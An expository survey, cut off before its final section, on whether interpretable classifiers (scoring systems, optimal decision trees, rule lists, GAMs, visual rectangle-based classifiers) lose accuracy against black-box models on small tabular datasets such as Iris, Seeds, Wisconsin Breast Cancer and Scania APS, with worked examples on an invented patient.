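# The accuracy cost of interpretable classifiers on small tabular datasets

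## What is being compared, and on which data?

An interpretable classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes by a rule that a person can read and follow. A black-box model uses a rule too large or too complicated for anyone to follow. The accuracy gap is the accuracy of the best black-box model minus that of the best interpretable one, measured on the same cases. The gap can be zero or negative, although many people who work with such models believe that the most accurate ones are bound to be opaque.

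The dispute is mainly about tabular data, where each column, such as age or the number of past strokes, means something by itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from raw data such as photographs, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Neural networks clearly outperform other methods on raw data, but whether they do so on tables is debatable, and an interpretable model has its best chance of competing on small tables.

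### Classes, features and accuracy

A classification dataset is a table in which each row is a case, such as a flower, a patient or a truck. One column gives the class of each case, and the others give its features, which are measured properties. A learning algorithm uses rows with known classes to build a model, which predicts the class of a new row from its features. Accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

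An accuracy figure means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting survival for every patient is right 79.4% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, reached 82.6%, about three points above that baseline. Breiman concluded that it was extracting little useful information from the data. A random forest reached 87.7%.

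A model can also look good because it has memorised its training cases, including their quirks and mistakes. This is called overfitting, and the remedy is to test the model on cases that weren't used to train it. In 1990 William Wolberg and Olvi Mangasarian used two pairs of parallel planes to separate benign from malignant breast samples. According to the notes in the University of Wisconsin Hospitals' *Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database* (1992), the planes fit the half of the data used to place them and classified 93.5% of the other half correctly. Only the result on the other half indicates how well the planes would classify samples from new patients.

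A single split into halves wastes data, and on a small table the result depends a lot on which cases land in which half. Cross-validation partly solves these problems. In ten-fold cross-validation, an analyst with 683 cases divides them into ten parts of 68 or 69, trains on nine parts, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. Every case then gets exactly one prediction from a model trained without it. Breiman used a similar method on his smaller tables. He held back a random tenth of the cases, trained on the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 such rounds.

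### How the black boxes predict

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about single features (is the petal shorter than 2.5 cm?), and every path through it ends in a class. Breiman's method trains each tree on a random sample of the training rows, drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. At each question, the algorithm can choose only among a few randomly picked features. Each tree votes on the class of a new case, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. This works because single trees are unstable. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and voting cancels many of them. Voting also makes the forest hard to read. Anyone can print the trees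 and follow one, but the prediction depends on the votes of 50 or 100 trees, and a change in one measurement may change any number of those votes.

Gradient-boosted trees grow one after another, each correcting the running total of those before it. Take a table in which 35% of the tumours are malignant. The model begins by giving every case a probability of 0.35. A malignant case is then off by +0.65 and a benign one by −0.35, and the algorithm fits a small tree to these errors instead of to the classes. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to each case's score, works out the errors again and fits the next tree, often for several hundred rounds. In symbols, the score after M trees is

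F(x) = F₀ + η·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)),

where F₀ is the starting score, each f is a tree and η is a small number such as 0.1. The function 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns the score into a probability. A single tree from the middle of the sequence is close to meaningless, since the 200th tree describes only what the first 199 left over. In the usual case, where each tree asks about several features, a reader would have to hold the whole sum in mind.

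A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in the most common design replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + w_n·x_n + b).

The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. For a problem with two classes, a final unit converts its sum into a probability with the same function that boosted trees use. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many passes through the data to reduce the error. A modest network for nine features, with two layers of 50 units, has 3,101 weights and constants. All of them can be inspected, but none represents anything a doctor could name, because each feature acts through every unit of the first layer and the second layer mixes those units again.

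### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A short decision tree shows how it reaches each decision, so it needs no separate explanation. For a black box, analysts often supply a post-hoc explanation, which is an approximate account of the model's behaviour made after training. Breiman's measure of feature importance is an early example. For each tree in a forest, he scrambled one feature's values among the cases that the tree had not seen in training, ran those cases through the tree again, and calculated how much the error rose across the whole forest. On the hepatitis data, two of the 19 features stood out. They were closely correlated, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%, compared with 12.3% using all 19. The measure identifies features that matter to the forest overall, but it does not explain how the forest used a particular patient's 19 values to make a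 prediction.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a post-hoc explanation as a separate model that is supposed to copy most of what the black box does. The copy cannot be perfect, since a perfect and readable copy would make the original unnecessary. Rudin wants interpretable models to replace explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She also counts any formula that a company keeps secret as a black box, however simple it is, but this ownership problem does not arise with models that a researcher trains on public data.

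Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) distinguish three grades of transparent model in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 works. A person can carry out the whole calculation of a "simulatable" model. In a "decomposable" model, each part makes sense separately. For a model to be "algorithmically transparent", a person need only understand the procedure that leads to the output. A decision tree with six leaves and one with 6,000 would fall into different grades, even if the same algorithm grew both.

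### The four datasets

Four public datasets recur in this literature, and a visual classifier that users build by hand was tested on all four in 2021. The datasets differ greatly in difficulty and in how small an accuracy gap can be measured on them.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Classes | Majority baseline | One case shifts accuracy by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 3 | 33.3% | 0.67 points |
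| Seeds | 210 | 7 | 3 | 33.3% | 0.48 points |
| WBC | 683 complete | 9 | 2 | 65.0% | 0.15 points |
| APS | 60,000 training, 16,000 test | 170 | 2 | 97.7% (test) | 0.006 points (test) |

The Iris dataset comes from a 1936 article by R. A. Fisher. It contains the sepal and petal lengths and widths of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three kinds of iris. A straight boundary separates one kind from the other two, but none separates those two from each other. The dataset's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, calls it "an exceedingly simple domain" and notes that two rows differ from Fisher's figures. Almost any method does well on Iris, and a difference of one percentage point between two models amounts to one or two flowers.

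Seeds is similar in size and kind. Researchers in Lublin took soft X-ray images of 210 wheat kernels, 70 each of the varieties Kama, Rosa and Canadian, and derived seven measurements of shape. The repository's *Seeds* (2012) page lists them as area, perimeter, compactness, length, width, asymmetry and groove length. Compactness is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, so it adds no information beyond those two columns.

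WBC, the original Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, contains clinical cases that Wolberg, a physician in Madison, reported as they came in. The repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) page dates the eight batches from January 1989 to November 1991. Each sample has nine features scored from 1 to 10, such as clump thickness, uniformity of cell size and bare nuclei. Of the 699 samples, 458 are benign and 241 malignant. Sixteen lack the score for bare nuclei. Analysts commonly drop these, as in SCI2S's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original) data set*, a copy kept at the University of Granada. That leaves 683 samples, 444 benign and 239 malignant. Studies that keep all 699 have to fill in the missing scores, so their results are not strictly comparable with the rest.

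A second table with nearly the same name causes more serious confusion. The repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) has 569 cases and 30 features, such as the radius, texture, perimeter and smoothness of cell nuclei, which software computed from digitised images. Wolberg and Mangasarian also contributed to this table. Papers often call either one "Wisconsin breast cancer" or "Breast Cancer", but a model's accuracy on one does not show how it ranks on the other. The quickest way to tell which table a paper used is to check the number of features.

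The Swedish manufacturer Scania released the APS dataset, which contains records from heavy trucks in everyday use. The labels show whether a failure came from the air pressure system, which supplies the brakes and the gear change. The training set has 59,000 negative cases and 1,000 positive ones. *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (Beikmohammadi, Hamian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test set has 15,625 negative cases and 375 positive ones. It also reports that 28 features lack values in more than 10% of the records, and that two of these lack them in more than 80%.

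In the APS dataset, the negative class consists of trucks with a failure in some component other than the air pressure system, according to the repository's *APS Failure at Scania Trucks* (2016) page. Descriptions of the dataset often mistake these for healthy trucks, but the task is to tell one kind of breakdown from another. Scania replaced the feature names with codes to protect its trade secrets. A reader can follow a rule built on coded features step by step but cannot judge whether it makes mechanical sense, which removes much of the benefit of readability.

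Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this table. A model that never flags an air pressure fault is right on 97.7% of the test trucks, so a model with 97% accuracy would rank below it even though it might catch most of the faults. Scania's own scoring rule weights a missed fault 50 times as heavily as an unnecessary check.

### Where the belief in a trade-off came from

The best-known early statement of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is Breiman's, in the same 2001 paper. He divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, which he said included 98% of them, assumes a formula for how the data were generated and estimates its constants. The second treats that process as unknown and judges an algorithm by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman belonged to the second, and he thought that more accurate prediction methods were generally harder to interpret. He gave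 decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors" and called this the Occam dilemma.

In Breiman's comparison on ten tables, the forest made fewer errors than a single tree every time, but the margins varied widely. The error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes table, but from 12.4% to 3.4% on a table of printed letters. On WBC, also among the ten, the error was 5.9% for the tree and 2.9% for the forest. Each round tested about 70 samples, so the tree made roughly four mistakes and the forest two. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then getting information out of the black box by other means. But he acknowledged that, according to his friends in biostatistics, doctors could interpret logistic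 regression and would choose interpretability over accuracy.

The picture that many people now have in mind came 15 years later from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In 2016 DARPA invited proposals for a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to produce explainable models and help users trust them appropriately. An accompanying chart plotted prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the readable, inaccurate end. Rudin, who reproduces the chart from the funding call, objects that no data generated it and that its axes have no units. DARPA's own slides for the programme's industry day in August 2016 have the word "notional" beside the explainability axis (DARPA, 2025). Five years later, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by DARPA's Matt Turek,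 still showed a version of the chart, again marked "notional" and with the techniques dated "circa 2016".

So the chart is evidence only of what its makers believed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues repeat the belief without the label, stating as fact that a model's performance trades off against its transparency. Rudin and colleagues reply that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off, although they accept a narrower one, that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small.

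Breiman's table of errors is stronger evidence than the chart because it rests on measurements. However, it compares the forest only with trees grown by CART, the algorithm that Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART picks each question in turn and never goes back to revise a bad one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the B that Breiman gave decision trees for prediction therefore applies to CART, not to decision trees in general. Newer algorithms can search for the best small tree in seconds or minutes, which the computers of 1984 could not do. Rudin makes a similar point about the linear models that Breiman considered. In a linear model, the predicted risk that a released prisoner will offend again can only rise or fall steadily with age. A model with a separate curve for each feature can let the risk fall and then level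 off, and it still fits on a sheet of paper.

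## How do the main interpretable classifiers work?

Most interpretable classifiers for tables belong to one of four families: weighted sums, decision trees, lists or sets of rules, and sums of curves. This section compares them using one invented patient. On the WBC scale from 1 to 10, the patient's sample scores 6 for clump thickness; 4 each for uniformity of cell size, uniformity of cell shape and bare nuclei; and 3 each for marginal adhesion and normal nucleoli. Higher scores on each of these features are associated with malignancy, and this sample is borderline.

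### Logistic regression and scoring systems

If p is the probability that a sample is malignant, the odds of malignancy are p/(1 − p). Logistic regression sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_n·x_n.

Raising x₁ by one point adds w₁ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^(w₁). This effect is the same for every patient and every starting value of x₁, so the weight is easy to interpret.

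The arithmetic is less easy. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, fitted a linear model to WBC with the lasso, a method that shrinks the weights and sets the less useful ones to zero. Their model predicts malignancy when this sum is positive:

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant, as in this score for a cell sample: 0.24 × clump thickness + 0.15 × cell size + 0.20 × cell shape + 0.10 × adhesion + 0.34 × bare nuclei + 0.13 × nucleoli − 4.98.

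For the invented patient, the sum is −0.09. This gives a classification of benign, but the margin is smaller than the rounding error in the printed weights. Few people could calculate the sum without a calculator.

A scoring system replaces the weights with small whole numbers. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2022) traces the idea to the 1920s, when Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. Doctors use CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for a past stroke. Its designers chose the points by hand, using what they knew about relative risks. The designers of SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, instead multiplied the weights of a logistic regression by ten and rounded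 them.

Rounding a model's weights to integers can distort the model badly. Liu and colleagues give the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first three features now count equally, and the last three, whose weights summed to 0.85, are dropped. Multiplying all the weights by 3 before rounding would give 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions, but there is no obvious way to know the best multiplier in advance.

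Ustun and colleagues avoid rounding by searching for whole-number weights directly. Their method, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM), minimises

share of training cases misclassified + C₀ × number of features used.

A further term, too small to affect accuracy, makes the algorithm prefer x₁ + x₂ to the equivalent 2x₁ + 2x₂. The constant C₀ is the price of a feature. On WBC, they trained on 80% of the samples, about 546, and set C₀ to 0.006, so each feature had to correct at least four training errors to earn its place. The resulting model predicts malignancy if

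clump thickness + uniformity of cell shape + bare nuclei − 10 > 0.

(The paper's figure lists cell size instead of cell shape.) The invented patient scores 6 + 4 + 4 − 10 = 4, which the model classifies as malignant. This model misclassified 2.2% of the remaining samples, and the lasso model misclassified 3.7%. With about 137 samples, that is three errors versus five. The difference is far too small to show that using whole numbers improves prediction, but the simplification did not visibly reduce accuracy.

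A higher penalty C₀ produces a shorter model. With C₀ at 0.025, *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) reports a WBC score with two features, 4 × cell size + 2 × bare nuclei, and a threshold of 17. Its average error in ten-fold cross-validation was 3.4%. The paper labels a score above 17 "benign", which must be a mistake, since high values indicate malignancy.

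SLIM gives only a class. A risk score also converts each total into a probability, which matters when a doctor must decide how urgently to act. RiskSLIM, a later method, searches for whole-number weights that minimise the logistic loss, which penalises a model most for giving a high probability to the wrong class. Rudin and colleagues report that it produced the 2HELPS2B score, which hospitals use in decisions about critically ill patients. RiskSLIM is slow because its general-purpose solver splits the possible solutions into groups and tracks those it has not yet ruled out, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. When Liu and colleagues gave it 15 minutes per model, it finished on a small table of mammograms, but on a table of credit records it ran out of time on every score with more than one feature.

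Liu and colleagues' own method, FasterRisk, takes three steps:

1. It finds a good model with ordinary decimal weights and a fixed number of features, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each stage.
2. It swaps single features in and out to collect other models that are nearly as good.
3. It tries about 20 multipliers on each model, rounds the weights one by one so that each rounding can compensate for earlier ones, and keeps the best result.

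This takes minutes and yields a whole collection of scores, from which a specialist can choose. One of the WBC scores is

5 × clump thickness + 4 × cell size + 3 × adhesion + 4 × bare nuclei + 3 × nucleoli.

A total of 70 points means a 35.7% risk of cancer, 75 means 50%, 80 means 64.3% and 90 means 85.4%. The invented patient gets 30 + 16 + 9 + 16 + 9 = 80 points, so the risk is 64.3%. A reader can also easily see what would change the result. If clump thickness were 4 instead of 6, the total would fall to 70 and the risk to 35.7%.

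A weighted sum cannot represent a feature whose effect levels off or reverses. Designers often get around this by turning the feature into yes-or-no questions. In one of Liu and colleagues' mammogram scores, a patient gets one point for being at least 45 and three more for being at least 60, so the effect of age rises in steps. A weighted sum also cannot make a high value of one feature matter only when another is also high, unless someone adds that combination as a separate feature. Rudin and colleagues write that scoring systems are not particularly useful for problems with more than two classes, which is a drawback on Iris and Seeds.

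### Decision trees, greedy and optimal

A small tree for WBC, again with illustrative numbers, first tests whether the cell size score is at most 2. If so, the tree classifies the sample as benign unless the bare nuclei score exceeds 5. If not, it classifies the sample as malignant unless the bare nuclei score is at most 2. The invented patient scores 4 on both features and so reaches a malignant leaf after two tests. The tree doesn't use clump thickness, so lowering it from 6 to 4, which nearly halved the risk under the FasterRisk score, doesn't change the prediction.

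Most software grows trees greedily. At each point the algorithm tries every available question and picks the one that best separates the classes at once. A common measure of how mixed a group is, entropy, is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of malignant cases. It is 0 for a pure group and 1 for an even mixture. The 683 WBC samples, 35% of them malignant, have an entropy of 0.93. Suppose that the question about cell size puts 430 samples on one side, 12 of them malignant, and 253 on the other, 227 of them malignant. The average entropy of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.29. If no other question brings it lower, the algorithm adopts this one and repeats the procedure within each group. At the end it usually prunes branches that contribute little.

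Some questions are useful only in combination, and a greedy algorithm can miss them. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two switches is on. Splitting on either switch alone leaves the failures evenly divided, so a greedy algorithm has no reason to start with either, although two levels of questions would predict every failure. Rudin notes that CART also does not optimise any overall measure of the finished tree. When a CART tree does badly, we can't tell whether trees are unsuited to the data or the algorithm missed a good one.

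The alternative is to define the best tree and search for it. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present an algorithm called GOSDT that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf on WBC has to correct at least seven samples to lower the penalized error, which is the error plus 0.01 per leaf. There are far too many possible trees to check one by one, so GOSDT uses bounds to discard most of them without evaluating them. A tree with a single leaf, which classifies every sample as benign, has an error of 0.35 and a penalized error of 0.36. The two-leaf tree that splits on cell size makes 12 + 26 = 38 mistakes, so its error is 0.056 and its penalized error is 0.076. The best tree's penalized error can therefore be no more than 0.076, which rules out every tree with eight or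 more leaves, since the leaves alone would add 0.08. The same limit rules out many unfinished trees. If an unfinished tree has at least three leaves, and the leaves that GOSDT has decided not to split further already misclassify 5% of the samples, its penalized error will be at least 0.08 no matter how the other leaves are split. GOSDT discards that tree and every tree that could grow from it. Each better tree it finds lowers the limit, so it can discard more candidates. When none remain, GOSDT has proved that no tree has a lower penalized error than the best one it found.

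GOSDT also identifies each subproblem by the samples it contains, which saves computation. Testing cell size and then bare nuclei can leave the same samples as testing them in the opposite order, and the algorithm then solves that subproblem only once.

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by up to ten on some tables. Rudin and colleagues report results for Monk 2, an artificial table used for testing algorithms. CART's tree had 16 leaves and was right on 69.4% of the test cases, while GOSDT's had nine leaves and was right on 73.2%.

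"Optimal" here means best for the training data, one value of λ and a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. It does not guarantee how well the tree will perform on new patients. GOSDT needs every measurement in yes-or-no form, which is easy on WBC because nine features scored from 1 to 10 allow at most 81 thresholds. A precise laboratory measurement can have hundreds, and each one enlarges the search. A popular shortcut is to ignore thresholds between neighbouring cases of the same class, but Lin and colleagues constructed a table on which this lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. In September 2026, *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) compared several tree-learning methods and could still run GOSDT and two of its rivals only on features already divided into yes-or-no questions.

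Much recent work is about speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) tightens the bounds by using a boosted black-box model to estimate how well a small tree could do. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices hurt performance a lot near the top of a tree but very little near the leaves, so their algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly only through the first few levels and fills in the rest greedily. They report that it is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss of performance.

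Trees handle combinations of features well and cope easily with three or more classes, but they are poor at adding up many small pieces of evidence. The SLIM rule above depends on whether three scores add up to more than 10, and a tree can reproduce it only by giving many different combinations of scores their own leaves. This weakness seems to matter on WBC, where *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (2013) reports an error of 5.9% for a CART tree with four leaves, against 3.7% for both logistic regression and SLIM and 2.7% for a random forest. The comparison did not include an optimal tree, which might have done better than CART's.

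### Rule lists and rule sets

A rule list is a series of conditions that a reader tries in order. The first condition that holds decides the class. An illustrative list for WBC has four lines:

1. If bare nuclei is 7 or more, predict malignant.
2. Otherwise, if cell size is 2 or less, predict benign.
3. Otherwise, if clump thickness is 5 or more, predict malignant.
4. Otherwise, predict benign.

The invented patient fails the conditions in lines 1 and 2 and meets the one in line 3, so the prediction is malignant.

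A rule set has no order. It predicts one class if at least one of its rules holds, and the other class if none does. The list above is equivalent to a set of two rules that predict malignant, one if bare nuclei is 7 or more, and the other if cell size is 3 or more and clump thickness is 5 or more. Each rule defines a box in feature space, and the rectangles and hyperblocks of visual classifiers are also such rules. The families of classifiers overlap. Rudin and colleagues point out that every rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, and that any tree can be turned into a rule list by writing out the path to each leaf.

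Algorithms for rule lists developed in parallel with those for trees. The older ones collect promising rules from the data and add them greedily. CORELS searches for the best list and uses bounds to discard alternatives, and GOSDT builds on this work. According to Lin and colleagues, CORELS could solve in under a minute problems that would have taken earlier methods weeks or years. Finding the best tree is exponentially harder than finding the best list, because a tree can branch on both sides. Some rule-list methods require the predicted risk to fall from each rule to the next, so a doctor can find the most urgent patients with the first few questions.

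Ordering the rules makes a list short, but it also makes each line harder to interpret on its own. Line 3 above applies only to samples that have failed the first two conditions, and the twentieth line of a long list applies only to samples that have failed the previous 19. Each rule in a rule set can be read alone, although several may apply to the same patient. Both forms classify a patient who narrowly misses every condition the same way as one who is far from meeting any of them.

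One variant, the M-of-N table, combines weak signs by predicting a class if at least M of its N conditions hold, so the reader only has to count. Ustun and Rudin's table for WBC has eight conditions, each requiring a score of at least 3 on a different feature, and leaves out only clump thickness. Five or more matches indicate malignancy, although the paper again gives the class as "benign". The invented patient has five matches (cell size, cell shape, adhesion, bare nuclei and nucleoli), so the table predicts malignancy.

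| WBC model | Features | Error on samples not used in training | Result for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso sum (Ustun and colleagues) | 6 | 3.7%, one split | −0.09, too close to call |
| SLIM, three features (Ustun and colleagues) | 3 | 2.2%, one split | 4 against 0, malignant |
| SLIM, two features (Ustun and Rudin) | 2 | 3.4%, ten-fold | 24 against 17, malignant |
| 5-of-8 table (Ustun and Rudin) | 8 | 4.8%, ten-fold | at least 5 matches, malignant |

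The errors in the ten-fold tests varied by 2.0 to 2.5 points between folds, so the ranking of these models could easily change on new samples.

### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the sum of logistic regression but replaces each weight with a curve. In its general form, with terms for pairs of features, it is

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

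With two classes, E[y] is the probability of malignancy and g turns it into log-odds. The algorithm learns each f from the data. If every f is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is logistic regression. If every f is a simple step function with whole-number steps, the model is a scoring system.

The reader sees one graph per feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis. To predict for a patient, the reader finds the patient's value on each graph and adds up the curves' heights at those values. Suppose the curve for bare nuclei rises steeply from 1 to 5 and is flat after that. A score of 10 then contributes the same amount to the log-odds as a score of 5, a pattern that a single weight could not represent.

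The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves with boosted trees, each using only one feature. On WBC, the algorithm uses clump thickness alone to fit a very small tree to the current errors, then cell size alone to fit another to the remaining errors, and so on through all nine features before returning to clump thickness. After many rounds, the model may have thousands of trees. But all the trees that use clump thickness depend only on its value, so the algorithm can add them together into one curve, after which the trees are no longer needed.

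Curves for single features cannot represent combinations of features, so EBMs add a few pair terms. A reader sees each pair term as a heatmap, a grid whose colours give the contribution of every combination of two values. Nine features form 36 pairs, but the 170 features of the APS dataset form 14,365, far too many to show. To choose among them, the standard software uses a method called FAST, which looks for the pairs that would most reduce the errors left by the single-feature curves.

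*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gets the pairs from a black box instead. Its method, TabDistill, starts with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Such a model is a large network pretrained on many tables, artificial ones in TabPFN's case, that can predict on a new table without ordinary training. For each case, a second program hides different combinations of features, up to 500 times, and records how TabPFN's prediction changes to find which features affect it jointly and not just separately. TabDistill then passes the few combinations found most often across all cases to an EBM, which learns their shapes from the data in the usual way.

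Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 tables, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. They ranked nine ways of choosing combinations by how well the resulting EBMs predicted. On the classification tables, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.05 and FAST 3.81 (lower is better). The results suggest that TabDistill has a consistent advantage, but its size is unknown because seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill and ranks do not show how much accuracy changed. The advantage shrank as the EBMs were allowed more combinations.

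TabDistill also uses post-hoc explanation more safely. If the explanation of TabPFN is wrong, the EBM gets a less useful pair of features and may lose some accuracy, but its curves and heatmaps still show exactly how it predicts. However, TabDistill can also select groups of three features, which a single heatmap cannot display.

### Equally accurate GAMs can disagree

A GAM's curves describe the model exactly, but they may not describe the world accurately. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained nine kinds of GAM on ten tabular datasets and found that the most accurate ones could have very different curves even when trained on the same data.

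Their best-known example is COMPAS, a table of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six features and a label for whether each was arrested again. Three of the GAMs had an AUC between 74.2% and 74.5%, where AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who was rearrested than to one who was not. One of them, built from smooth curves called splines, showed a strong effect of race, while another, a version of the EBM that always updates the most useful feature next, showed almost none. In the spline model, risk also rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, but in a third model, which favours flat curves, the length of stay had no effect.

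These disagreements are possible because features overlap. If race is correlated with other columns, a model can predict equally well from race or from those columns. The standard EBM is trained on each feature in turn, which spreads the effect among them. The version that picks the most useful feature concentrates the effect in a few, and its curve for race is flat even if the model has learned the same pattern from other columns. Checking only that curve for bias would therefore be misleading. Chang and colleagues also found that this version's errors increased more for some small groups than overall. On a table of incomes, its loss was 5.3% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

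Some differences can be checked against outside knowledge. In a table of intensive-care patients, many healthier patients had no measurement of how well their lungs supplied oxygen to the blood, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM's risk curve drops sharply at exactly 332, which reveals the substitution. The spline model could not bend so abruptly, so it smoothed out the drop and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. The EBM's risk curve also dips at blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds.

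Some sharp features, however, are artifacts of the model. In another test, the researchers generated outcomes from smooth curves, so they knew the right answer, and the tree-based models still drew jumps near 175 and 225. Chang and colleagues, who include Rich Caruana, a co-developer of the EBM, recommend tree-based GAMs overall. A cautious user would train more than one kind of GAM and trust a pattern only if it appears in several or there is independent reason to expect it.

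### Three senses of readability

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) assigns each method it compares to one of the three grades of transparency that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish. It classes decision trees, greedy or optimal, as simulatable by hand, and logistic regression and EBMs as decomposable into separate weights or curves. Its example of a method that is only algorithmically transparent is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the known cases most similar to a new one and predicts their most common class. The procedure is easy to explain, but there is no compact rule to inspect, and checking a prediction means searching the whole training table.

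Such labels apply to models of reasonable size, and size can matter more than the family. Although the three-feature SLIM score is a weighted sum, anyone can work it out in a few seconds, so it is easier to simulate than most trees. A logistic regression with 170 weights has the same form, but nobody would calculate it by hand. Ustun and Rudin cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. By that standard, a WBC model that uses all nine features is at the upper limit.

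A decision tree can become too large to read as a whole while its individual predictions stay easy to follow. A balanced tree with 6,000 leaves, for example, needs only about 13 questions to classify a patient. In a weighted sum or a GAM, every feature contributes to every prediction, so each prediction becomes harder to follow as features are added. The number of leaves is also an imperfect measure of a tree's interpretability. Babbar and colleagues cite a study in which people found trees with fewer leaves more interpretable, but preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

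Reading the parts of a model separately can also be misleading. In a large linear model with correlated features, a weight gives the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay fixed, but real patients may never differ in that way. For instance, cell size and cell shape tend to rise together, so the weight on either one depends on whether the other is in the model. Pair terms cause a similar problem in an EBM. If bare nuclei appears in its own curve and in three heatmaps, its effect on a patient's score is the sum of four readings, and the curve alone can give the wrong impression.

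## How can a user build a classifier by drawing regions on a plot?

A user can build a classifier by plotting the cases, drawing rectangles around groups that belong mostly to one class, and combining the rectangles into a rule. Wagle and Kovalerchuk (2021) describe this method in *Self-service Data Classification Using Interactive Visualization and Interpretable Machine Learning*. They call it the Iterative Visual Logical Classifier (IVLC), and their software is called SPCVis. The interactive part dates from their *Interactive Visual Self-service Data Classification Approach to Democratize Machine Learning* (2020), and the 2021 chapter adds an automated version for larger tables.

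### Many features on flat plots

An ordinary scatter plot shows only two features. Shifted Paired Coordinates show more by placing several scatter plots side by side and joining each case's points with lines. In Wagle and Kovalerchuk's example, a case has the eight values 8, 1, 3, 9, 8, 3, 2 and 5. The first plot has feature 1 on the horizontal axis and feature 2 on the vertical axis, so the case appears at (8, 1). In the next three plots it appears at (3, 9), (8, 3) and (2, 5). Three lines connect the four points.

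A reader can recover all eight values from this path, which is why the authors call the method lossless. Principal component analysis compresses many features into two new ones, so a reader can't recover the original values from the plot. Parallel coordinates, an older lossless method, give each feature its own vertical axis, so the same case needs eight points and seven lines. If the number of features is odd, SPCVis uses one of them twice, so the nine features of WBC fill five plots.

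The pairing of the features matters a great deal because a single rectangle can capture only a pattern in the two features of its own plot. Eight features can be paired in 105 ways. If the user pairs feature 8 with 1, 3 with 7, 5 with 2 and 6 with 4, the same case passes through (5, 8), (3, 2), (8, 1) and (3, 9).

A plot that includes every value can still hide some of them. Each WBC feature takes only ten values, so a plot of two features has 100 possible positions for 683 samples. Many samples land on the same point, and where both classes share a point, the class the software draws last hides the other.

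### The interactive loop

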